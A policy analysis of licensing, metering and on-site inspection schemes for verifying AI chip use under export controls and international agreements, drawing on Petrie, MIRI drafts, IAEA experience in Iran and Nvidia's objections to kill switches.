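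For chips without secure memory, Petrie describes a version in which the chip generates a new request containing random data each time it starts. The owner forwards the request to the regulator, who signs it and sends it back. The chip accepts only an answer to its latest request, so it doesn't need to keep a record of old licenses. The drawback is that every restart requires an exchange with the regulator.

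### Thousands of locks on one chip

An attacker can unlock the chip by defeating any one of the firmware design's few critical parts. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes new hardware to address this weakness. The chip's designer would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a simple, essential operation, such as addition or sending data left or right at a junction. It allows that operation only if it has recently received permission.

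The block generates a random nonce and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use. The authorizer signs a license for that nonce and returns it. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and at zero the block stops working. A few stopped blocks are enough to corrupt the chip's calculations, so an attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

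The blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random-number generator needs as few as 70 more. Petrie rounds the total for a block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Physical attacks become much more work. A focused ion beam, a tool that can cut and rewire circuits on a finished chip, might disable one block, but the attacker would have to make thousands of precise edits to every chip. The features on the most advanced chips are also smaller than most such tools can resolve. The main design stores only a public key, so the attacker has no secret to extract. Petrie would add some blocks that use other methods, including one without cryptography, so that a mathematical breakthrough would not be enough to unlock the chip.

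Petrie designed the system mainly to stop a secret private project, with perhaps $1 billion to spend, from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Petrie describes resisting a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as the more ambitious goal. A state might also have helped make the chip, so Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes. A rival government would probably want to take part in that work before it trusted the result.

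#### Why nobody can hoard these licenses

A license for the firmware design works on the right chip whenever the owner loads it, but a license for a security block works only for the nonce that the block is currently waiting to have signed. The owner can't request licenses in advance, because the block hasn't generated its future nonces yet, and can't reuse an old license, because the block has moved on to another nonce.

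The chance that a new nonce would happen to match an old license is tiny. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Petrie imagines a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, which comes to about 3.7 trillion licenses. The chance that a new nonce matches one of them is about 1 in 10^26. (Petrie's own figure is ten times higher because of a slip in the multiplication, which makes no practical difference.)

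An owner might still try to build up a large allowance inside a running chip by requesting licenses faster than the chip uses them. But the authorizer sees every request and can refuse to sign too many, or the designer could cap the allowance.

With frequent renewal, the million chips in Petrie's example would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 per second, from the secure hardware that guards the private key. Each renewal would also send roughly 10 kilobytes out of each chip. Petrie notes that owners may worry about what else that data could contain, especially in an air-gapped data center. The worry is reasonable because an outsider can't easily distinguish random numbers from encrypted secrets.

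### Moving the chip wipes the allowance

A thief normally has to unplug a server to carry it out of a building. In the hardware design, losing power sets every block's allowance to zero. The 5,000 stolen chips would arrive unable to do any useful work, even if they had received fresh licenses an hour before the theft. The thief could avoid this only by keeping the chips powered throughout the journey.

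In the firmware design, unplugging a chip also erases the unused part of its current license. But the spare licenses in memory survive, and the chip loads the next one when it restarts. A regulator that wanted stolen chips to be useless on arrival could not allow spare licenses, and honest owners would then need a new license after every power cut.

Honest owners also lose unused license time when their chips restart. A chip that restarts on the third day of a week-long license loses the other four days. If its licenses are stored in fuses, each restart also burns another fuse, so a chip that restarts often would run out of fuses sooner. Petrie notes that a chip could keep its unused time through a restart if it had rewritable memory that nobody outside could alter, but then a thief who stole the chip could use that time too.

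Losing the allowance at power-off does not help if the host government seizes the hall, keeps the electricity on and disconnects the network. The chips keep whatever remains of their licenses. With the firmware design and three spares, they could run for up to 27 days at 1.7 GHz. With the hardware design, they could run until the blocks used up the allowance they held at the time of the seizure. This scenario matters most in an agreement between rival states, where the suspect already controls the building and does not need to move anything. Protection then comes almost entirely from short licenses, although Petrie recommends making them last at least several days so that owners have time to deal with a network failure.

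### A meter is not a clock

In both of Petrie's designs, a license runs out through use rather than on a set date. The firmware version counts clock cycles, and the hardware version counts operations. An owner could store a chip with unused firmware licenses in a warehouse for a year and find them all still valid.

The hardware design has a related weakness. Its allowance falls only when the chip does work, so a government that seized a running hall could leave the chips powered but idle and still have the allowance weeks later, when it had brought in its data and was ready to use them. Petrie writes of daily licenses, but in this design "daily" can only mean enough operations for a typical day.

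| What the license counts | Does it run down while the chip is on but idle? | Does it run down while the chip is unplugged? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | Yes, if the metered clock keeps ticking | No | Measures running time better than work done |
| Operations | Hardly | No | The meter must cover every useful kind of arithmetic |
| Calendar time | Yes | Yes, if a battery keeps the clock going | An attacker may slow or stop the clock |

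Petrie chose clock cycles for the firmware design because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to running time, which is easy to regulate. Chips also tend to have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. But cycles are only a rough measure of computation. A newer chip does more arithmetic in each cycle, so the same license would allow more computation.

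Operations are closer to what most AI agreements would limit, since rules about training runs usually set thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP). But AI chips can also multiply matrices of whole numbers, and a meter that counted only FLOP would miss those operations. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities worth counting, including memory transfers, traffic between chips and energy use. Many of today's chips count several of these for performance tuning, but the user can reset the counters. A licensing meter would need counters that the user can't reset.

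When most people hear that a license lasts a week, they think of calendar time. Measuring licenses that way would also deal with both the warehouse and the idle hall. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats accurate timekeeping as a basic requirement for any promise that depends on time, but it is hard to guarantee in a chip that an adversary holds. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker could try to slow a clock by changing the temperature or interfering with its power supply. They suggest putting a battery inside a protected enclosure to keep the clock running during shipping and storage. The designer then has to decide what the chip should do when the battery dies.

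A regulator could combine the methods by issuing a license that expires after a set number of operations or on a set date, whichever comes first. An attacker would have to defeat both the meter and the clock to get more computing out of a chip, but an honest owner would also have two mechanisms that could fail.

### Who signs the licenses

For export controls, the simplest arrangement is for one government to sign the licenses. The United States could then refuse a license quickly and without anyone's consent, but foreign buyers would need its permission to keep using hardware they had paid for. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling and expects many states to find such concentrated power unacceptable.

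Petrie thinks the manufacturer should not decide who gets a license, even though it might seem more neutral, because it would have a commercial reason to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one. The regulator could make the decisions and sign the licenses, and the manufacturer could deliver them, since it already has servers that send updates to its customers.

In the firmware design, the manufacturer could turn off license checks even if it never signs a license, because its key authenticates the firmware that performs them. Anyone who stole that key, or an employee who misused it, could sign firmware that skipped the checks. A foreign government that trusted the license authority would still have to trust the manufacturer, Nvidia, and probably the country where Nvidia is based.

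Several states could sign jointly. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie and three coauthors apply this idea to a more ambitious system, in which a supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure makes an AI chip follow agreed rules. Changing the rules would require signatures from certain key states or a large majority of participants. Petrie and coauthors argue that this would make it hard for one state to use the rules for its own political ends, and would give smaller states some reason to trust stronger states' promises.

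The number of states that must sign a license determines who can stop whose chips. If every state must sign, any one of them can stop all the chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, a state that breaks the agreement can keep its own chips running by licensing them itself. Some proposals would instead require several independent governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but if they all have to agree, each can protect its own chips by objecting.

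A threshold in between avoids both problems. Petrie gives the example of two-thirds, which would require six of nine signatories to sign a license. No state could run its chips on its own signature alone, and it would take four to block a renewal. An agreement between only the United States and China has no threshold in between, because each can stop the other's chips unless one signature is enough, in which case neither can. They could add a third signatory and require two signatures out of three, but both would have to trust the third party, which would have the deciding vote whenever they disagreed.

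Joint signing also makes a thief's job much harder, because they need six keys instead of one. If all nine signatures are required, though, permanently losing one state's key would disable every chip. This danger is greater in the hardware design because the public keys are wired into the circuits and can't be replaced after manufacture. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key does not unlock them all.

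Nobody has built such a system for AI chips. Ansari rates joint cryptographic control as speculative and finds no prototype. One open question is what should happen when a signatory does not answer. Even with a working system, a chipmaking state could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the controls, as Petrie and three coauthors acknowledge in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

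### What is ready and what is still on paper

Many of the parts needed for such chips already exist. Commercial chips check firmware signatures, produce attestations and count their own activity, and engineers have built compact circuits for checking signatures. Nobody has combined these parts into a licensing system that can resist a hostile owner. In April 2026 Ansari rated hardware off-switches and secure on-chip metering as needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari thought licensing based on existing commercial security features needed engineering work but no fundamental research.

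That fits Petrie's 2024 estimate that a proof of concept in firmware would take about three months and a sturdier version about six. Al Ramiah and colleagues also call the firmware route easy to implement, but rate its resistance to tampering as low. Petrie asked for independent experts to attack the design before anyone relied on it, and proposed paying outsiders to report flaws.

The commercial precedent has weakened. Intel On Demand, the service that O'Gara and colleagues cited, sold licenses for features such as faster compression and encryption on some server processors. The comparison was always limited, because a customer who bought no license still had a working processor. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025 and is winding the program down. Newer "Granite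 Rapids" processors do not include it, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. Intel's experience shows that selling locked features can fail commercially, but it is weak evidence of whether licensing would resist an attack.

No American law requires operating licenses either. The original House text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) started with location checks and gave the Commerce Department up to a year to assess whether to add other mechanisms. Representative Foster's planned licensing bill would go much further.

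Even a legal requirement would leave many chips without these controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips already in use will stay in service for a long time after new ones include them. A firmware update could add the controls to some of the existing chips. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases, which might persuade a law-abiding cloud company. Someone holding smuggled H100s has no warranty and would presumably never install the update.

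New hardware takes longer. CNAS estimated that development would take 18 months to four years and, according to Ansari, that it would take about four more years before enough chips in use had the mechanism. If leading chipmakers started in January 2027, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035.

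## The case for checking chips on site

An agreement between rival states before the 2030s would have to cover chips much like today's. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier could rely on remote signals from such chips inside a hostile country. As far as they can tell, nobody has tested the chips rigorously enough to rule out that a well-equipped state could extract a chip's device key and use it to fake the chip's replies. They also think that licenses enforced by firmware would be very unlikely to withstand a state's attacks on their own. Better-protected chips would take at least two years to develop, and each side would then need to be confident that the other had not hidden a backdoor in them.

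Supporters of on-site checks conclude that inspectors have to visit in person. An inspector who finds 625 empty spaces in the racks knows that the servers have gone, whatever replies the verifier has been receiving. In CSET's simulations, pings were at least as cost-effective as inspections, but these compared ways to catch smugglers, who don't usually have a chip laboratory. Inspections also need little new technology, but the host has to let foreigners into some of its most valuable buildings.

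### Counting chips, filming them and guarding the exits

Under the scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, each country declares the data centers that house its AI chips and lists the chips in a registry. Inspectors then visit the data centers and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If inspections are too infrequent to catch a host that moves chips and uses them between visits, the verifier can add continuous monitoring.

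Cameras are one way to check chips on site. Data centers already have many, but a verifier would not trust footage from the host's cameras, so the inspectors would probably install their own. Scher and Thiergart would aim them at the chips, where they could record someone removing a server, adding an undeclared one, or opening a case to tamper with its contents.

The other is joint control of the exits. A building with 12,500 servers has only a few doors and loading docks, and guards from both sides could watch those. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points to a precedent in the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, inspectors could monitor the gates of designated former missile plants. They could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to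 carry a banned missile, and in some cases x-ray it, but they could not enter the plant. Chips are harder to stop at a gate than missiles because an H100 fits in a backpack, so guards at a data center would have to search people as well as trucks.

A building's electricity use provides a rough cross-check on how many chips it holds. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If 5,000 of those chips were removed, the building's demand at full load should fall by 6.5 megawatts, or 5%. Ordinary changes in workload could hide a drop that small, and a host could make up the difference with electric heaters. The method is better suited to revealing undeclared chips, and it works poorly where old and new chips share a building.

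### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector doesn't have to examine all 100,000 chips to discover that 5,000 are missing. If the inspector picks one entry at random from the registry, there is a 95% chance that the chip is there. The chance that *n* randomly picked chips are all there is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, the inspector needs that figure to be no more than 5%:

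0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

Fifty-nine checks are therefore enough. If only 1% of the chips are missing, the same calculation with 0.99 gives 299.

| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one gap |
|---|---|
| 5,000 (5%) | 59 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 299 |
| 100 (0.1%) | about 3,000 |
| 17 (0.017%) | about 16,000 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total number at the site. Fifty-nine checks would also be enough for a site with 10,000 chips and 500 missing. Sampling can therefore find large diversions with few checks, but it needs many more to find small ones.

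The inspector also has to spread the checks across servers. If the host removed whole servers, examining all 64 chips in eight servers counts as only eight checks, because the eight chips in each server are either all present or all gone. The chance of finding a gap is then 34%. To reach 95%, the inspector has to look for 59 different servers.

#### How a host could spoil the sample

If the host chooses which 59 chips to show, it will choose chips that are on site, and the inspection will pass whether 5,000 chips are missing or none. Picking chips at random from the racks has a similar flaw, because a missing chip can't be picked. The sample has to come from the registry, and the host has to produce each chip on the list. The inspector should also draw the sample after arriving, because a host that received the list a day early could fetch those 59 chips from wherever they were.

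A state could also cheat by moving chips between inspections. Suppose it declares 5,000 chips in each of two buildings but has secretly sent 5,000 of them elsewhere. It can truck the remaining 5,000 to whichever building is due for inspection next. Both buildings would pass every inspection, however many chips the inspectors checked. To prevent this, the verifier could inspect both buildings on the same day, or seal the chips in the first until it had finished inspecting the second.

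The trick also requires the chips in one building to pass for those listed in the other. If inspectors only read the labels, the host can print new ones, and Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers offer little protection against an adversary. Inspectors can instead have each chip sign a nonce in front of them. Even if the host has copied the keys, it still needs convincing hardware in the right slot. The inspectors can disconnect the server from the network so that no other machine can answer for it, open the case, and give the chip a task a cheap substitute could not finish in time.

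### What a draft treaty would require

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their November 2025 paper drafts an agreement to be led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site. They estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

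Each country would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared sites and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers or other identifiers where available. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they were.

With that rule alone, a chip that left the day after an update could stay in the records for three months without anyone making a false statement. The draft also requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer. A technical body set up by the agreement would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. In an emergency, the country could move the chips first and report the move as soon as practicable.

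Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the technical body had arranged to certify their destruction. Otherwise, a host with 100,000 chips could keep using 5,000 of them elsewhere, the same number as in the imagined theft, by falsely claiming that 5% had failed in a year.

The draft suggests, as an example, that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A host that learned of their arrival at the airport might still have time to return servers it had removed. Returning 625 servers in 12 hours would mean reinstalling about one a minute, which would be difficult but perhaps not impossible for a large crew. However, the draft calls for continuous verification on site rather than relying on surprise visits. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements.

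The permitted methods also include remote deactivation, which would let the agreement's Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. That would require chips with a suitable mechanism, so the draft also has a rule that works with any chip. If the technical body finds that its methods can't provide enough assurance, the operator must power down the hardware, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that it stays off.

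Both remedies have a political weakness. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China. It would take active decisions by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Under the draft, either country could apparently block the shutdown of its own chips. The other would then have to treat the veto as a sign of cheating and respond outside the Council.

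The rules also apply only to clusters that someone has declared or found. An inspector at a declared site can show that chips are missing, but not where they went. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Five thousand missing chips split among five secret buildings would put about 1,000 in each, the size they are unsure about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from monitoring known ones, and would rely partly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

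### The time between visits

If inspectors come on the first of every month and the 5,000 chips leave on the second, nobody will notice for about 30 days. There is also a 5% chance that the inspectors' 59 checks will fail to reveal the missing chips, which could then go unnoticed for another month.

Visits at unpredictable times make it harder to plan a removal. If visits are completely random and average one every 30 days, a host that removes chips today has a 21% chance of being inspected within a week. But some gaps will be much longer than a month, with a 14% chance that nobody will come for 60 days. The verifier could guarantee a visit every month and add surprise visits in between.

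Seals help inspectors find out what happened while they were away. A seal is a tag, wire or label that should show a mark if anyone opens it and closes it again. If the seal on a rack is intact, the servers have probably stayed inside since the last visit. But a broken seal raises no alarm by itself, so inspectors learn of it only when they return. Technicians also have to open racks to repair servers, and someone from the verifier would have to be there to replace the seals.

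Cameras can shorten the delay to minutes if they send pictures to the verifier, but many hosts would not allow that, and some of the most important sites may have no outside connection.

### Checking a site that has no network

Militaries and intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons to air-gap their AI chips. Any outside connection could let attackers in and stolen data out. A regular heartbeat could also help a rival locate a secret facility or work out when it is active. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that security agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that future treaties may have to cover those uses too. A state would then have to prove it was complying without revealing what it most wanted to hide. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at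 sensitive sites, though they acknowledge that countries might see such exceptions as unfair.

An air gap prevents remote check-ins, but inspectors can carry the messages by hand. One visit could run as follows:

1. The inspectors draw a random sample of chips from the registry and generate a nonce for each. They bring the nonces in on paper or on a disc that the host can examine.
2. A technician disconnects each selected server from the building's internal network and enters the nonce.
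3. The chip signs the nonce together with its usage counter reading and the ID of its current license.
4. The host reads the answers before they leave. It can see what they contain but can't change them without invalidating the signatures.
5. The inspectors take the answers away and check them against the chips' public keys.
6. If the results are satisfactory, the verifier issues the next batch of licenses and a courier brings them in. Scher and Thiergart note that a physical drive is enough for this.

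The host will worry that the drive could bring in malware and that the answers could leak secrets. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably reached an air-gapped plant on a USB drive. The answers are less dangerous because they are small. A common type of digital signature takes up less than 100 bytes, so 59 of them come to under 6 kilobytes and fit on a few printed pages. Even if every byte carried hidden data, the answers would be far too small to hold an AI model, though they could hold a password.

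Petrie's hardware design would be much harder to use in such a building, because a courier would have to carry out about a gigabyte of random-looking data each time 100,000 chips renewed their licenses. The parties might prefer to keep a guarded signing device on site.

Signed usage counters that the host can't reset give inspectors some information about how chips were used between visits. Suppose the host takes a chip away, runs it for three weeks and returns it the day before the inspection. The chip is in its slot and signs the nonce correctly, but its counter includes three weeks of use that should be missing from the site's own records. The host could falsify those records, so the inspectors would want to compare them with the power meter or camera footage.

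Hand-carried licenses give a host a reason to admit inspectors, because if it refuses entry, no new licenses arrive and its chips eventually stop. A regulator that wanted the chips to stop within a week could deliver only a week's worth of licenses at a time, but its couriers would then have to visit every air-gapped site every week. With monthly deliveries, the host could keep running its chips for up to a month after refusing entry. If the host had already found a way around the firmware licenses, withholding new ones would not stop its chips.

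### A system without mutually trusted chips

Nonces and counters still depend on the chip to some extent. In another MIRI paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Cankaya proposes avoiding that dependence and argues that rival states should give up trying to build a complex chip that both can trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides would accept, and the paper reports that they succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

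The proposed system uses network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic passing through a cable. It works as follows:

1. The verifier installs taps on the cables that connect groups of AI servers to the rest of the data center.
2. Each tap turns the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it is practically impossible to find different data that gives the same code.
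3. The verifier receives only the hashes. The host keeps the original data and calculates the same hashes itself, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The host must supply the matching data to a small air-gapped group of computers inside its own building.
5. At least three computers check the data and repeat the AI computation that supposedly produced it. The host trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the third.
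6. A short verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree.

Both sides need to trust only a few simple parts, such as optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber by joining two strands of glass. Either side can examine these parts under a microscope or take them to a laboratory.

Cankaya's system is mainly meant to show what chips are doing, but it can also help show whether they are present. Its taps produce a steady stream of hashes, so the verifier would notice if a tap stopped producing them. This is another heartbeat, but from equipment that the verifier supplied and whose surroundings it can monitor. A host that removed a group of servers would have to explain why their traffic had ended. It might report them as idle, but an inspector could then visit to check whether they were still there.

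The same sampling arithmetic applies to records of computation. If 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95.1% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya argues that the odds favor the verifier because a state cheating secretly has to avoid detection every time.

However, the system needs a lot of physical security. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring the outer perimeter, the taps' cabling, everyone who enters the building and every device they touch. Sensors would check for radio or sound signals that might carry data past the taps. Inspectors would examine other parts, including any seals, in random samples. Cankaya regards seals as a useful extra layer but doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that reliably reveals tampering by a top-tier state without guards or cameras watching it.

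Nobody has built the whole system, and some of the necessary parts don't exist yet, though similar taps already monitor traffic at stock exchanges. Cankaya published the design as a working draft for experts to criticize. The target cost is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Confirming that the chips are still in the building is much simpler, and inspectors and cameras are already available for it.

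### What nuclear inspectors lost in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with this kind of monitoring. It operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world, and has over 23,000 seals in place, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Its remotely read cameras also report their own condition, so the agency can detect a fault or loss of power without a visit. Iran is an example of a state that gradually withdrew its cooperation.

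In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) explains that Iran let the cameras keep running but agreed to hand over the recordings only later. According to reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), its staff could service the equipment every three months, and the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. The agency hoped to fill in the missing period once the deal was working again.

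In June 2021, apparent sabotage at a workshop in Karaj, Iran, that made parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges destroyed one of the four cameras the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had there. Iran later removed the rest. In November, The Algemeiner's *IAEA Chief Says Time Running Out to End Stand-Off Over Iran Workshop* (2021) reported that the destroyed camera's footage was missing. The agency installed replacements in December, but IAEA (2022) could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime. It concluded that it could no longer recover a full record of the rotor tubes and bellows, two centrifuge parts, that Iran had produced since February 23, 2021.

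The seals still provided some information. When Iran moved machines from Karaj to Natanz, inspectors found them still under seal and could confirm that they were not operating. But the seals could not show whether Iran had other machines, and without the camera recordings the agency could not tell whether a different workshop, at Esfahan, had started production. Iran's envoy said Iran would keep the cameras' memory cards until the deal resumed, according to Crisis Group.

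When Iran removed more cameras in June 2022, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, estimated that the agency had three or four weeks before it would lose what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what exists and where it is (The Iran Primer's *Part 3*). According to Crisis Group, he later told the agency's board that a new baseline would take considerable time to establish and would be less certain the longer the gap lasted.

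Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, which helped them keep track of the uranium itself until Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025. By September, the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium too. The agency concluded that it would never be able to restore the record for centrifuges and their parts (quoted in Institute for Science and International Security, 2025). As of November 19, 2026, Iran had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran had also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the agency had never been able to inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

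The most direct lesson for chips is that a host can withhold recordings kept on site in a dispute. An air-gapped data center would probably insist on storing camera footage inside the building, as Iran did with the memory cards. Regularly sending out a hash of the footage, as Cankaya's taps do with network traffic, would let the verifier confirm later that nobody had altered a recording, but the verifier could not use the hash to reconstruct footage that the host refused to release.

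### How chips differ from uranium and centrifuges

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium or centrifuges. Each chip is a separate object that can carry its own key, whereas uranium can be divided, mixed and chemically converted. Iran made its own centrifuge parts, so once the cameras were gone, nobody outside the country knew how many existed. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so if a host country bought all its chips abroad, the verifier could use the manufacturers' records to work out how many there should be. After a gap in monitoring, it could restore the count by finding them all again. This would not work in a country with its own chip factories unless inspectors monitored those as well.

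If missing chips were returned, counting them would not reveal what they had done in the meantime. Uranium enrichment leaves physical traces that inspectors can often detect years later, but a chip that has spent a month on a forbidden training run looks the same as one that has been idle, unless it has a usage counter that the host can't change. Recovering the chips would not undo the violation either, because the host could keep copies of the trained model. Missing chips are also hard to find because they emit no telltale radiation and, as Scher and Thiergart note, are difficult to distinguish from other computers at a distance.

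Data centers are also busier than most places where the IAEA uses seals. Sealed nuclear material may sit untouched for years, while technicians regularly replace failed servers. Putting one seal on each of the 12,500 servers in the imagined building would take more than half as many seals as the agency uses worldwide.

The Iranian case also shows why a state might refuse access even if it had nothing to hide. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026)). A rival could use a register of every large AI cluster to choose what to bomb or sabotage. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips into fewer sites because other countries could disable them more easily if an agreement broke down. A government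 that expected such an attack would have good reason to keep some of its chips off the register.

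## The case against built-in check-ins and shutdown

Fear of an attack is one reason to keep chips off a register, but buyers and manufacturers have other reasons for not wanting chips to report to anyone or depend on anyone's permission. Opponents often discuss tracking and shutdown together, but a chip that only sends heartbeats keeps running whatever the verifier decides. Worries that a hacker could seize the off switch, or that a rival could stop renewing licenses, therefore apply mainly to operating licenses. Complaints about security holes, costs to honest firms and untested technology apply to heartbeats as well.

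### Nvidia's objection to a built-in switch

The best-known version of the case is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which the company's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025. Reber argues that everyone else can exploit a control built for one party. When researchers find a way to interfere with a processor, its maker normally fixes it, as manufacturers did with the serious processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. A mandatory kill switch would be a flaw that the maker had to leave in place. Good security also relies on several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't bring down the whole system. An attacker who gained control of a kill switch could stop every chip that obeyed it. Nvidia notes that its processors are in MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems.

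Most of those machines would probably fall outside the rules now under discussion. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a draft of the Chip Security Act that excluded consumer hardware and devices outside data centers. But hospitals and traffic authorities can rent computing from data centers, so shutting down the chips they depend on could still do a lot of harm.

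Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the US government introduced in 1993. The government would have held a copy of each chip's key so it could listen in. Researchers found serious flaws, and Nvidia argues that the backdoor's mere existence made people distrust the system. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found in 1994, let users keep the encryption while locking the government out. Exploiting it was more like a smuggler getting around a license check than a hacker taking over other people's chips.

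The argument is also weaker against expiring licenses, which have no "off" command for a hacker to send. A thief who stole the regulator's signing key could issue extra licenses, but those would keep chips running. To stop chips, an attacker would have to block renewals or destroy the key. Some risk of remote disabling already exists, since someone who stole the key that authenticates Nvidia's firmware could presumably sign an update that disabled chips, though they would still have to get it installed. Licensing would add seriously to that risk, because a data center that can keep working without updates today would stop if it received no new licenses.

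Nvidia also objects to taking control away from the owner. Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He rejects the comparison with features that find or erase a lost phone, because those are optional and the user controls them. He approves of monitoring software that customers run knowingly and by choice. Nvidia's 2025 position was therefore compatible with a voluntary heartbeat, and the company launched one four months later.

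### Depending on a rival for renewals

Suppose a government has bought 100,000 American chips that need a new license every week, which cost about $3.75 billion at the price in the Russian smuggling case. If the government quarrels with Washington over something unrelated to AI, an ordinary export ban would stop it from buying more chips, but the ones it has would run until they wore out. If Washington stopped renewing the licenses, all 100,000 could be idle within about a week. Licensing extends a supplier's power from future sales to computers the buyer already depends on, and the supplier could threaten a shutdown in negotiations without ever carrying it out.

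A cautious buyer might accept worse chips to avoid the risk of the supplier cutting them off. As an invented example, suppose imported chips are twice as fast as domestic ones, and both cost the same and last five years. The imported chips would do more work in total unless the supplier cut them off in the first two and a half years. But the supplier is most likely to do so during a crisis, when the buyer may need the chips most. A government could therefore reasonably prefer the slower chips for its armed forces and essential services, even if it expected to get less computing from them.

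If enough buyers made that choice, the controls would be self-defeating, because American regulators would have no authority over the replacement chips. Transformer raises the same concern about location tracking, with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei as the likely beneficiary, but adds that Chinese suppliers were still far behind in quality and scale. That gap gives American regulators some leeway for now, but their rules could help Chinese suppliers close it sooner.

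Heartbeats don't create this dependence on the supplier, because the chips keep running even if a heartbeat is missed. With licenses, joint signing would prevent the supplier from cutting a buyer off alone, but if every signature is required, any one of the signing governments could do so. Between the United States and China, the dependence would at least be mutual.

Foreign buyers may also suspect that heartbeats are a first step toward shutdown, and at least one cosponsor of the Chip Security Act does want to go beyond tracking. Representative Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act covers the tracking part. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that his planned licensing bill would cover the other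 part by requiring a license check before an advanced chip could connect.

A legal promise could partly reassure buyers. The draft that CSIS describes would have prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, whereas Huizenga's June 2026 text states only that Congress is not requiring a kill switch. Even the stronger promise would depend on American law, which a later Congress could change.

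### What followed when China questioned Nvidia

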